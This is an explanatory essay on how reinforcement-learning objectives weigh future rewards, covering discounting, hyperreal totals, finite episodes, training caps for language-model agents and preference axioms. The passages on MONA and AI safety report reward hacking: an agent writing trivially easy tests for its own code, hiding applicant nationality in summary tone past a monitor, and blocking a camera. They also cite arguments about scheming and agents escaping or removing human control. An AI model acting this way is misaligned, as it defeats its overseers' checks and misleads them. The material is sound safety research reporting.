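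Chichilnisky instead lets the discount rate fall over time. In a model of a renewable resource, an optimal plan exists if and only if the rate approaches zero. The warehouse shows why. Suppose the weight on day t is proportional to 1/t² instead of 0.4ᵗ. Postponing tidying from day t to day t + 1 gains a reward of 1 on day t and loses 2 on day t + 1. This is worthwhile only if day t has more than twice the weight of day t + 1, which is true for days 1 and 2 but not from day 3 onward, so the best plan is to tidy on day 3. The agent will carry out this plan if it keeps counting from the original day 1, but not if it restarts the count each morning.

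### Weighting discounted and average reward

In MDPs it makes sense to replace the limit with the average reward, since an agent that alternates between rushing and tidying gets rewards that have an average but no limit. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz trace this kind of objective to a 1982 paper on managing a state's road surfaces, which combined discounted and average reward.

Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, found that an optimal policy may not exist for such an objective. They also found that randomised stationary policies can do better than deterministic ones, and that policies that depend on the time can do better still. The warehouse illustrates both findings, again with γ = 0.4 and λ = 1/2:

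- From disorderly shelves, the best deterministic stationary policy tidies at once and scores 1.4. An agent that tidies with probability 0.1 each morning, and otherwise packs, scores about 1.48. It still tidies eventually, so its long-run average is 2.
- From orderly shelves, no stationary policy scores above 2, which is the score of careful packing. Rushing once, tidying the next day and then packing with care forever scores 2.06. A stationary policy can't do this, because it can't rush on the first orderly day and refrain on later ones.

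An agent can still get as close as it likes to the upper limit on its score, using a method that Liu and Filar (1995) describe in *Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation*. The agent picks a date after which the discounted part can barely affect the score, follows a policy with the best average from then on, and works backward from that date to choose its earlier actions. If the best average is the same from every state, the upper limit is λ times the best normalised discounted score plus (1 − λ) times the best average. For the disorderly warehouse, that is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

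Liu and Filar also point out that the conflict disappears when γ is close enough to 1, because a Blackwell-optimal policy is then best for both parts and therefore for every λ. In the warehouse this happens when γ is above one half. The mixture matters only when γ is low enough for the two parts to favor different policies, and those are the cases where an optimal policy may not exist.

We can also get a best policy by replacing the average with a second discounted sum whose discount factor is close to 1. Feinberg and Shwartz report that an optimal policy then exists in every finite MDP and that we can compute it. If we give equal weight to normalised sums with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the best plan for the disorderly warehouse is to pack for three days and tidy on the fourth.

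This policy must also depend on the time step. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994) proves that stationary policies, which ignore the time step, may not even come close to the best score. Because both parts of the objective are discounted sums, it is again a dictatorship of the present.

### Infinite totals of different sizes

Ord leaves the rewards undiscounted and measures their total with hyperreal numbers. These extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small numbers, and they obey the same basic rules of arithmetic. Marcus Pivato had explored their use for utility streams in a 2008 working paper.

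We can write a hyperreal number as an endless sequence of real numbers. We add two sequences term by term, and compare them using a free ultrafilter, which sorts sets of positions into large and small. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree on a large set of positions, and one is greater than another if its terms are greater on a large set. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes (5, 5, 5, ...). The sequence (1, 2, 3, ...) is an infinite number called ω. It is greater than every real number, because only finitely many of its terms are less than or equal to any given real number, and finite sets are small.

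The value of a reward stream is the hyperreal number given by its running totals.

| Reward stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | 1, 2, 3, ... | ω |
| (2, 2, 2, ...) | 2, 4, 6, ... | 2ω |
| (0, 1, 1, ...) | 0, 1, 2, ... | ω − 1 |
| (0, 2, 2, ...) | 0, 2, 4, ... | 2ω − 2 |
| 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, ... | √ω, rounded down |

In the disorderly warehouse, packing anyway is worth ω and tidying at once is worth 2ω − 2, so tidying is better by an infinite amount. Each day of delay lowers the value by 1, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. The gain in the last row is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of ω, so it does not change the long-run average.

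### Which demands the values meet

Hyperreal values satisfy Pareto and anonymity for the same reasons overtaking does. An extra reward of 1 on one day raises the value by exactly 1, and swapping two rewards leaves the value unchanged. Once we fix an ultrafilter, the ranking is complete, and adding the same stream to two others never changes how they compare.

Continuity fails, as it does for the overtaking criterion, because (ε, ε, ε, ...) is worth εω, which is infinite for every positive real ε.

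The Basu–Mitra theorem doesn't rule out infinite values, because it concerns only real-valued objectives. Its proof uses uncountably many separate intervals, which can fit on the hyperreal line but not on the real line. For example, if ω is an infinite hyperreal, the intervals from zω to zω + 1 never overlap, because zω and sω are infinitely far apart whenever z and s are different real numbers. Similarly, the value bω + a − b gives the streams (a, b, b, b, ...) the order that no real-valued score can represent.

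### Values that nobody can determine

The theorems of Zame and Lauwers still apply, because they concern complete rankings whether or not numbers represent them. Every stream has a definite value once we fix a free ultrafilter, but nobody can specify such an ultrafilter.

For the lorry schedule (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, and so on. Its value is ω + 1 if the ultrafilter counts the odd days as large, and ω if it counts the even days as large. For the other schedule, (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the values are reversed. One schedule is better by exactly 1, but we can't say which.

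The dependence can be much larger. Ord shows that the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... equals either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, so even its sign is undetermined.

Ord responds by asserting only what holds for every ultrafilter. This gives the same ranking as von Weizsäcker's version of overtaking, so it leaves the lorry schedules unranked. It ranks (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) above the same stream delayed by a day, because the delay lowers the value by an infinitely small amount. Rounding each finite value to the nearest real number would make the two streams tie.

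Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them count the odd days as large, the average value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is 1/4, which is also the limit of its discounted sum as γ approaches 1. Both lorry schedules would average ω + 1/2 and tie, as they do under limit discounting. But Ord hasn't found a way to define such an average in general.

### Why the order of times matters

Rearranging infinitely many rewards can change a stream's value. For example, shipping on 99 days in every 100 is worth about 0.99ω, but the same rewards can be rearranged so that shipping happens on only 1 day in every 100, which is worth about 0.01ω.

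Even a delay can cause an infinite loss. If we put a 0 in front of (1, 2, 3, ...), every reward still arrives, just a day later, but the value falls by ω. Ord argues that Pareto requires the delayed stream to be worse, because subtracting 1 from every day's reward also gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...).

The method therefore needs a fixed order of times and a fixed starting point. An agent with a first step has both, but Ord sees no way to apply the method to an infinite population that has no natural order. We also have to use the same steps for every plan, because the same warehouse is worth ω if we count a reward of 1 each day and 7ω if we count a reward of 7 each week.

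### What an agent could compute

A program can't store a free ultrafilter, but many comparisons in a known, finite MDP don't require one. If a stationary policy's running total after t steps approaches gt + h as t grows, where g is the average reward and h is the bias, its value is infinitely close to gω + h. The agent can store g and h and compare policies by g first and then h, as average overtaking does. If the running total keeps oscillating around gt + h, as it does for the lorry schedules, the exact value depends on the ultrafilter, and the agent needs a further rule, such as average overtaking, to compare plans with equal averages.

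Ord recommends the overtaking criterion for ranking streams because it is simpler. Hyperreal values also measure how much better one plan is than another, and an agent can use them in further calculations.

Those calculations fail if the rewards can themselves be infinite. A stream that gives ω at every step should be worth ω × ω = ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, ...) has running totals 1, 4, 9, and so on, so it is also worth ω², even though its reward is smaller at every step.

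Hyperreal values also don't guarantee a best plan. In the earlier investment example, cashing in at step n is worth (1 − 1/n)(ω − n). This value increases with n, but never cashing in is worth 0.

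## Fifth choice: give the agent a last step

An engineer can also have the agent stop after a fixed number of steps n. Its objective is then the undiscounted sum u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ. Researchers call one such run an episode.

### Adding up meets every demand

The sum of a stream of n rewards rises when any reward improves, stays the same when two rewards are swapped, and changes only slightly when the rewards change slightly. Any two such streams can be compared by their sums. The difference between their sums stays the same if we drop a first reward they share or add the same stream to both.

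The impossibility theorems no longer apply, because their proofs require infinite streams. Lauwers's shift moves rewards along an endless line of days. On n days, every rearrangement splits into finite cycles, so even full anonymity is consistent with Pareto. The Basu–Mitra proof requires infinitely many days between any two points on its list of fractions, but n days allow only 2ⁿ streams of ones and zeros.

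If rewards can take any real value, three of the demands force us to rank streams by their total reward. As in Nakamura's proof for the long-run average, anonymity and the axiom about adding the same stream let us spread any total evenly over the days. Pareto then ranks the stream with the higher daily reward first.

A finite MDP with a last step always has a best plan, and the undiscounted Bellman update finds it. For the endless warehouse, the estimates grew forever, from (3, 1) to (5, 3) to (7, 5) and so on. With a last day, these pairs are the best totals for one, two and three days, starting from orderly shelves and from disarray respectively. With three days left and orderly shelves, the agent packs with care twice and rushes on the last day, for a total of 7. Its best action depends on how many days remain, so the state must include that number.

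The limit has to come from outside the agent. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* distinguishes a planner that looks a fixed number of stages ahead from one whose task ends at a time not known in advance, such as a journey to some location. If the agent's own actions determine when the task ends and nothing limits how long it can wait, the problem in Vallentyne's example returns: postponing is always better, so there is no best plan.

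### How developers train language-model agents

Most language model developers already make this choice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. Each token is an action, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The model often receives a single reward at the end, for instance 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if not.

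Agents that use tools have longer episodes, but these are also capped. *FC-SWE* (2026) and *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) train agents that repair software, and *VSearcher* (2026) trains one that searches for information.

| Training set-up | Context limit (tokens) | Turns or tool calls | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FC-SWE* | 65,536 | 100 | 30 minutes |
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | 65,536 | 60 | Not stated |
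| *VSearcher* | About 30,000 | 30 | 2.5 hours |

An episode can run longer than a model's context window. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used to help train the open model GLM-5.2. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from that and its latest turns. It can do this up to three times, so an episode can be up to four times as long as the context of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. The objective uses γ = 1, and the final reward is credited to the summaries as well as the work. With the working model held fixed, replacing the worst of three summarisers with the best raised success on a coding benchmark from 49 to 55.5 per cent.

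Cursor, the company behind the Tab assistant, chains stretches of work together in the same way. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hard tasks that may take the agent hundreds of tool calls.

The caps are mostly there to limit the amount of computing. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* gives this reason for its cap of 60 turns in training, and allows 150 turns and twice the context in evaluation. Methods also differ in how they treat runs that reach the cap. Yang and colleagues describe one that gives zero reward to any response over the limit, so the model learns to finish in time. *VSearcher* leaves such runs out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the agent learns much less from them about the limit.

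### When the episode can end early

Discounting a reward that comes only at the end of an episode can change the ranking of policies. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove when it does in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents receive 1 at the end for meeting a goal, such as reaching a target without a collision, and 0 otherwise.

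If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted reward is γᴴ times the probability of success. The factor γᴴ is the same for every policy, so discounting doesn't change how the policies rank. If an episode stops at a time T that depends on what the agent does, each success counts for γᵀ, so early successes count for more.

Suppose a careful plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 100 steps, while a hasty one succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes 10. With γ = 0.99, the results are:

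| | Careful plan | Hasty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Episode always lasts 100 steps | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Episode ends when the plan does | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Either case, with γ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Setting γ = 1 removes the bias. Adalat and colleagues show that with some discounting, the score understates the probability of success by at most ξ if γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H). For H = 100 steps, limiting the error to 5 percentage points requires a γ of at least about 0.9995.

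Experiments with language models show the same preference for speed. In *ProCredit* (2026), with γ = 0.95, the shortest of several successful attempts at a task almost always received the most credit. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters learned to take 9 and 20 per cent fewer turns, respectively, than models trained with a standard undiscounted method. Raising γ to 1 improved scores by about 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 9-billion and 13 for a 35-billion.

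Discounting favors quick solutions, which does no harm when the quickest solution is also the best. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Lower values of γ pushed the model towards the optimal strategy of halving the range with each guess. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also departs from the usual practice by discounting from turn to turn.

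Developers can reward speed without changing γ. Composer 2's training subtracts a penalty that rises with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty rises more slowly as these numbers grow, so an extra call adds more to the penalty on an easy task than on one that already needs hundreds.

### The last five days of a machine

An agent with a last step has no reason to preserve anything beyond it. Suppose it runs a machine for a 30-day episode. Each day the machine works, the agent can service it and earn 8, or skip the service and earn 10. Skipping carries a 5 per cent chance that the machine breaks that night, after which the agent earns nothing. The table shows the best expected total after each choice, for different numbers of days left.

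| Days left, including today | Service today | Skip today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | Skip |
| 2 | 18 | 19.5 | Skip |
| 3 | 27.5 | 28.5 | Skip |
| 4 | 36.5 | 37.1 | Skip |
| 5 | 45.1 | 45.2 | Skip |
| 6 | 53.2 | 53.0 | Service |

Skipping a service gains 2 today but loses an expected 5 per cent of the remaining value, so it is worthwhile once that value is below 40. The agent therefore services the machine for 25 days and neglects it for the last five. This raises its expected total from 240 to about 245, but leaves a 23 per cent chance that the machine is broken at the end. If the owner planned to use the machine for another month, the owner's expected loss is about 55.

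Hiding the date would prevent this. An agent that had to make the same choice every day would expect 240 from servicing and only 157 from skipping. But a language model can often infer how far into the episode it is from the length of its context. Ending the episode with a constant probability each night would also remove the final rush, but it would make the objective a discounted sum again.

### A chain of short horizons

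Suppose the owner runs one 30-day episode after another on the same machine. Each agent neglects the machine for the last five days of its episode, so the machine lasts about 4.4 episodes on average and earns about 1,084 in total. Daily servicing would pass that figure on day 136 and keep earning. The sequence of agents doesn't maximise anything the owner cares about, even though each agent maximises the sum for its own episode.

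A sliding horizon avoids this particular failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead each time. If N is at least 6, the plan always includes enough future value to justify servicing the machine today, so the agent services it every day. If N is 5 or less, it never does.

Neither arrangement counts rewards past the horizon. Suppose an upgrade lowers today's reward by 100 and raises every later day's reward by 1. The gains make up for the loss after 100 days, but an agent that looks 30 days ahead counts a gain of at most 30, so it never upgrades. Delayed harm is worse. If dumping waste raises today's reward by 1 and lowers the reward 40 days later by 50, the agent dumps every day. From day 41 onward, it gains 1 each day from new dumping and loses 50 from earlier dumping that it can no longer undo.

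The usual fix is to add a value for the state in which the episode ends. If the agent gets a bonus of more than 40 for a working machine on the last evening, it services the machine every day, so a rough guess at the bonus is enough here. In general, the right bonus is whatever the machine will be worth from then on, which for a business with no closing date is the value of an endless stream of rewards.

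### The safety case for short horizons

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, see an advantage in agents that are indifferent to the distant future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expects any AI plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and to need a long time horizon. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that a myopic agent, one whose objective covers only the near future, is more likely to give up a kind of power once it has finished using it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents its N-step planner as a safety mechanism because the planner never puts resources into new capabilities whose benefits come only after N steps.

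*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would reject. It targets hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a check now to collect more reward later.

MONA optimises each action for its immediate reward, as if γ were 0. This alone would make the agent very short-sighted, so the reward includes an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, provided the overseer can see in advance why each step is good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not any later ones. An agent with an ordinary objective has an incentive to influence them all.

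They compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which its own tests graded. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs.
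- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.
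- **Pushing blocks past a camera.** An agent on a small grid earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. With a long enough optimisation horizon, the agent blocked the camera's view and pushed in two blocks. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one block, as intended.

In the third setting, when Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons made the hack more likely. They also describe an intermediate version, which counts the next M rewards and then adds approval for the state the agent has reached. This approval serves the same purpose as the bonus for a working machine.

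When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because the summary could influence the copy. The overseer has to base approval on its own predictions, without waiting for the outcome. MONA also can't stop a hack that fits into one step, such as a program that hard-codes the expected answers.

### What short sight costs

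MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The reward in Go is exactly right, so giving up such moves is a pure loss. When the reward may be wrong, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the error. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

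An agent without any approval signal loses more. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gave a language model questions that required following a chain of links through a database. When the model took the best-looking link at each step, its accuracy fell rapidly as the chains grew longer. Keeping several candidate paths open helped only a little. The experiment changed how the model chose its steps, not its training, and a far-sighted approval signal might supply the missing judgement.

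How much this matters depends on the work the agent does. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* expects demand for agents with long-term objectives, for example to run factories. *Scheming AIs* (2023) agrees that developers face considerable pressure to build them, but questions whether safety research needs them. People can judge the results fairly soon when an agent finds bugs in a codebase, runs short experiments or writes papers under supervision.

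### Limits by law

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal limit on long-term planning agents. If an advanced agent maximises its reward and people might withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process. Testing is unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that "developers should not be permitted to build" such agents, and that governments should control the resources needed to make them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains that testing is difficult because testers may have to give a system the chance to escape human control to find out whether it would.

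*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests enforceable limits on an agent's measured level of agency, much like emission standards. Development of any agent above the limit would have to stop.

Any such law needs to measure the planning horizon, and the training objective is a poor measure of it. A coding agent with γ = 1 gives full weight to everything in its episode and none to anything later. Its formal horizon might be 60 turns, which could take minutes or days depending on the tools. Developers can also lengthen an episode by chaining summaries together. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that an AI system might even manipulate the measure of time, for example by stopping and restarting its internal clock. A rule about what the finished agent can plan would avoid these problems, but it would depend on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

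### Agents that stay on

An assistant that runs all day may finish one task, keep notes and start the next, with no last step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. It distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from long-term memory, which carries information between sessions. An assistant can have such memory even if all its tasks are short. In that case, the sum of rewards within each training episode doesn't determine how the assistant should weigh today's task against next month's.

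It also leaves open whether the trained model's own aims extend beyond the end of an episode. Training discourages a model from giving up reward within an episode for later benefits. In the machine example, an agent that kept servicing the machine to the end would earn about 5 less. But if an action with later benefits doesn't reduce reward in the current episode, such as leaving a useful file for the next session, a model with longer-term aims earns the same reward as one without them. *Scheming AIs* examines a harder case, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power afterward.

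The evidence on this question is mostly indirect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time yet write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce far-sighted behavior. They say MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts that training on tasks with many successive steps will produce longer-term aims by default, although it suggests that myopia may be easier to instil and check than other properties.

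Models can also learn habits from accidental features of their training runs and keep them in later use. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model trained on 2.3 million recorded coding runs, all of which kept the code in a folder called "/workspace". When the code was somewhere else, the model still looked for that folder, and its pass rate fell by 40 per cent on tasks that didn't give the location. A fixed episode length is the same kind of regularity, so a model might learn to wrap up after 60 turns even when its work has no end. That habit wouldn't show that the model is indifferent to what happens afterward.

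## Test the objective under chance, over time and across several people

A rule that ranks fixed reward streams sensibly may still work badly when outcomes are uncertain, when the agent can change its plans over time, or when it serves several people. An engineer can test a candidate objective in each of these situations before training.

### Four axioms for gambles

The standard test for choices under chance comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. They required any ranking of lotteries to be complete and transitive, and to meet two further conditions:

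- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and some third option C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity here concerns small changes in probabilities, not in rewards as it did in Diamond's theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions exactly when each outcome can be given a numerical utility so that the lotteries rank by expected utility.

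Some natural objectives fail these tests. An agent that scores streams by the lower limit of their running average gave 0.09 to each of two mirror-image streams but 0.5 to a coin toss between them. This violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good streams to tie with them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a small decision problem to show that hard limits on risk also fail. In a similar case, suppose a warehouse owner wants to ship as many parcels as possible with at most a 1 per cent chance of an injury. Plan A ships 300 parcels with a 2 per cent chance, and plan B ships 200 with a 1 per cent chance. Plan A breaks the limit, so B is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the warehouse opens at all. Plan A then has a 1 per cent chance of an injury and ships 150 parcels on average, while plan B ships only 100,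 so A is better. The coin toss has reversed the ranking of the two plans, which violates independence.

An objective that fails the test can still have a best policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, consider an agent for which some event is an unacceptable risk. The agent ranks plans with no chance of the event by expected reward. It ranks all other plans below them, and only by how likely the event is. Two safe plans with rewards of 2 and 3 therefore tie if each is given a 1 per cent chance of ending in the event, so independence fails and no reward function can express the ranking. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that such an agent still has an optimal policy for tasks with a last step, and that a generalised Bellman equation describes this policy.

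### The axiom that produces a reward

The four axioms assign a utility to each history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. We could define a step's reward as the change in utility it causes, but that reward might depend on the entire past. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward that depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues show that such a reward requires one further axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

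The axiom is easiest to understand when γ = 1. Suppose a coin toss will give the warehouse either a good week or a bad one, and the owner must add a day of tidying before one of the two. The axiom requires the agent not to care which week the tidying delays. Either way, the warehouse has a one in two chance of the extra day, and the good and bad weeks remain equally likely.

A discounting agent would rather delay the bad week. If the good week is worth 10, the bad week is worth 2 and γ is 0.9, a day's delay lowers the good week's value by 1 and the bad week's by 0.2. The general axiom offsets this preference with a biased coin. The delayed week gets probability 1/(1 + γ) and the other week gets γ/(1 + γ), and at those odds the agent must be indifferent to which week is delayed. With γ = 0.9, the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19.

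A reward follows in one step. Let u be the utility from the four axioms, with u = 0 for the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. Take any step t and any history h, and apply the axiom to h and the empty history. This gives

u(t, then h) + γ × 0 = u(t) + γ × u(h).

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy all five axioms exactly when they can be represented by a utility function in which the utility of a history is the reward of its first step plus a discount factor γ times the utility of the rest. The discount factor may differ between kinds of step but always lies between 0 and 1.

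The formula can also be used to measure γ. Two consecutive identical steps have a utility of u(t) + γu(t), so if the owner values two days of careful packing at 1.9 times one such day, γ is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this in an algorithm that works out rewards and discount factors from comparisons.

An owner's dislike of variation can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the first day brings a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses a reward of 0 or 1 for the second day. An owner who dislikes variation enough wants a total of 1 every time, so the agent should choose whichever reward did not come up on the first day. The value of the second day's reward therefore depends on the first day's result. The designer can fix this by including that result in the state.

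### How endless runs enter

The theorem covers only rankings of finite histories. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues add the separate assumption that one policy is at least as good as another if, after some step, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. When γ = 1, this is the strict form of the overtaking criterion, which allows no shortfall after that step.

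A policy with a higher average reward is always preferred from some point on, and bias decides between policies with equal averages. But the second result assumes that each policy's total reward converges after the average is subtracted at each step. The totals for the two lorry schedules never converge, and the schedule with the higher total keeps changing, so neither is at least as good as the other. The ranking of policies is therefore incomplete, even though the completeness axiom holds for all finite histories in this example.

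The theorem therefore leaves open how to rank endless streams when γ = 1. Bowling and colleagues describe their assumption as one simple way of handling infinite sequences, and earlier papers use others. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless run as the limit of the utilities of its opening stretches. They note that this limit may not exist, in which case some policies can't be compared. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis adds an axiom of impatience, which requires discounting in the long run.

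| | What the axioms rank | Main axiom about time | Factor on later rewards | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | A starting state together with a policy | Today's preference about tomorrow's plan matches tomorrow's | Can exceed 1 at some steps | Discounting must win in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite runs | The past doesn't affect how futures compare | Any positive number | Limit of the openings, if it exists |
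| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Between 0 and 1 | Eventual preference, possibly incomplete |

The axioms about time are closely related. Bowling and colleagues prove that if the discount factor can be larger than 1, their fifth axiom is equivalent to the condition that the past doesn't matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a stronger condition, additivity, gives undiscounted sums.

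All three papers allow the discount factor to vary, and Pitis explains why with an agent that walks forever along a cliff. The agent can jump from the high path to the middle one and from the middle to the low one, but it can't climb back up. Walking the low path forever is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. For the other values, suppose the best plan is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and that waiting one step before jumping lowers that value by 10 on either path.

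With a fixed γ, delaying the jump by one step reduces value by 1 − γ times as much as never jumping does. If γ is 0.9, never jumping must therefore reduce value by 100, which makes the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20. The middle path comes out 10 higher whatever γ is, which reverses the intended order. A discount factor of 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path gives the intended values of 50 and 0.

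### Gambles with no break-even point

Putting the average strictly before the bias violates the continuity axiom. Suppose the warehouse starts in disarray, and compare three plans:

- **A:** tidy, then always pack with care, for (0, 2, 2, 2, ...).
- **B:** tidy, rush the next day, then never tidy again, for (0, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...).
- **C:** never tidy, for (1, 1, 1, 1, ...).

A ranks first because it has the highest average. B and C both average 1, but B's running total is 1 higher from the second day, so B ranks second. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. If the gamble gives A with probability p, its expected total after n days is n + p(n − 2), while B's total is n + 1. For every p above zero, the gamble's expected total eventually exceeds B's, so the gamble ranks higher. With p at one in a million this takes about a million days, but the ranking depends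 only on the long run. When p is zero, the gamble is just C, which is worse than B, so no value of p makes the two equally good and continuity fails.

With discounting, the break-even probability is 1 − γ for any γ above one half, so when γ = 0.99 the gamble ties with B at p = 0.01. This probability shrinks as γ rises, which is why a single γ close to 1 can rank a finite set of policies by average and then bias, but can't do the same for all gambles between them.

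An engineer could accept the violation. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that rankings which satisfy the other three axioms still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, and the agent uses later entries only to break ties in earlier ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act in steps. Its main example is an outcome so unsafe that no gain makes up for any chance of it. An agent that ranks averages first gives a permanent improvement the same priority, so it would give up a million parcels today for a one in a trillion chance of shipping one extra parcel every day forever.

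### A preference that reverses with time

An objective is time consistent if a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps arrive. Hyperbolic discounting is the standard example of an objective that is not time consistent. It gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive, so the weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, illustrate the problem with a choice between $1 on some day and $1.10 on the day after. With k = 1 the values today are:

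| Days until the earlier payment | Value of $1 | Value of $1.10 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.550 | $1 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | Tie |
| 365 | 0.00273 | 0.00300 | $1.10 |

An agent that plans a year ahead decides to wait for the $1.10. But if it measures delays from the present again on day 365, it faces the choice in the first row and takes the $1.

Another trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent has a claim to $1 on day 365. Today it exchanges the claim for $1.10 on day 366. On day 365, that later payment is worth only 55 cents to it, so it accepts 60 cents in cash. The agent regarded each exchange as an improvement when it made it, but it ends up with 40 cents less than if it had kept the original claim.

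With a constant γ, a day's delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ whether the delay comes tomorrow or next year. The agent therefore waits if 1.1γ is more than 1 and takes the $1 otherwise, whatever the date. For an agent that always measures delays from the current day, only constant discounting has this property. When day t arrives, the agent will weight day t + 1 relative to day t as it now weights tomorrow relative to today. To avoid a reversal, it must already use that same ratio for days t and t + 1. If the ratio is γ, the weights have to be 1, γ, γ², and so on.

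Some objectives from earlier sections fail this test because they restart in the same way. An agent using Chichilnisky's mixed criterion postponed tidying again on the seventh morning. A planner with a sliding horizon always intends to neglect its machine in the last five days of its plan but never does, so the inconsistency is useful here.

### Keeping the original clock

An agent can use hyperbolic weights consistently if it keeps counting from the day it started. On day 365 it gives the next day 366/367 of the present day's weight, so it waits for the $1.10 as planned. But its policy depends on the date, so a stationary policy is no longer enough.

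Hyperbolic weights can come from an unknown risk of closing, in which case the agent has a good reason to use them. On day 365, with k = 1, an agent that treats its survival so far as evidence of a low risk puts its chance of surviving another day at 366/367, as it expected to at the start. Its preference reverses only if it forgets how long it has survived and goes back to its original estimate of the risk.

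Moghimi and colleagues argue that the 2019 paper that brought hyperbolic discounting to deep reinforcement learning missed this dependence on the date. Their method lets the policy change over time and performed better on Atari games.

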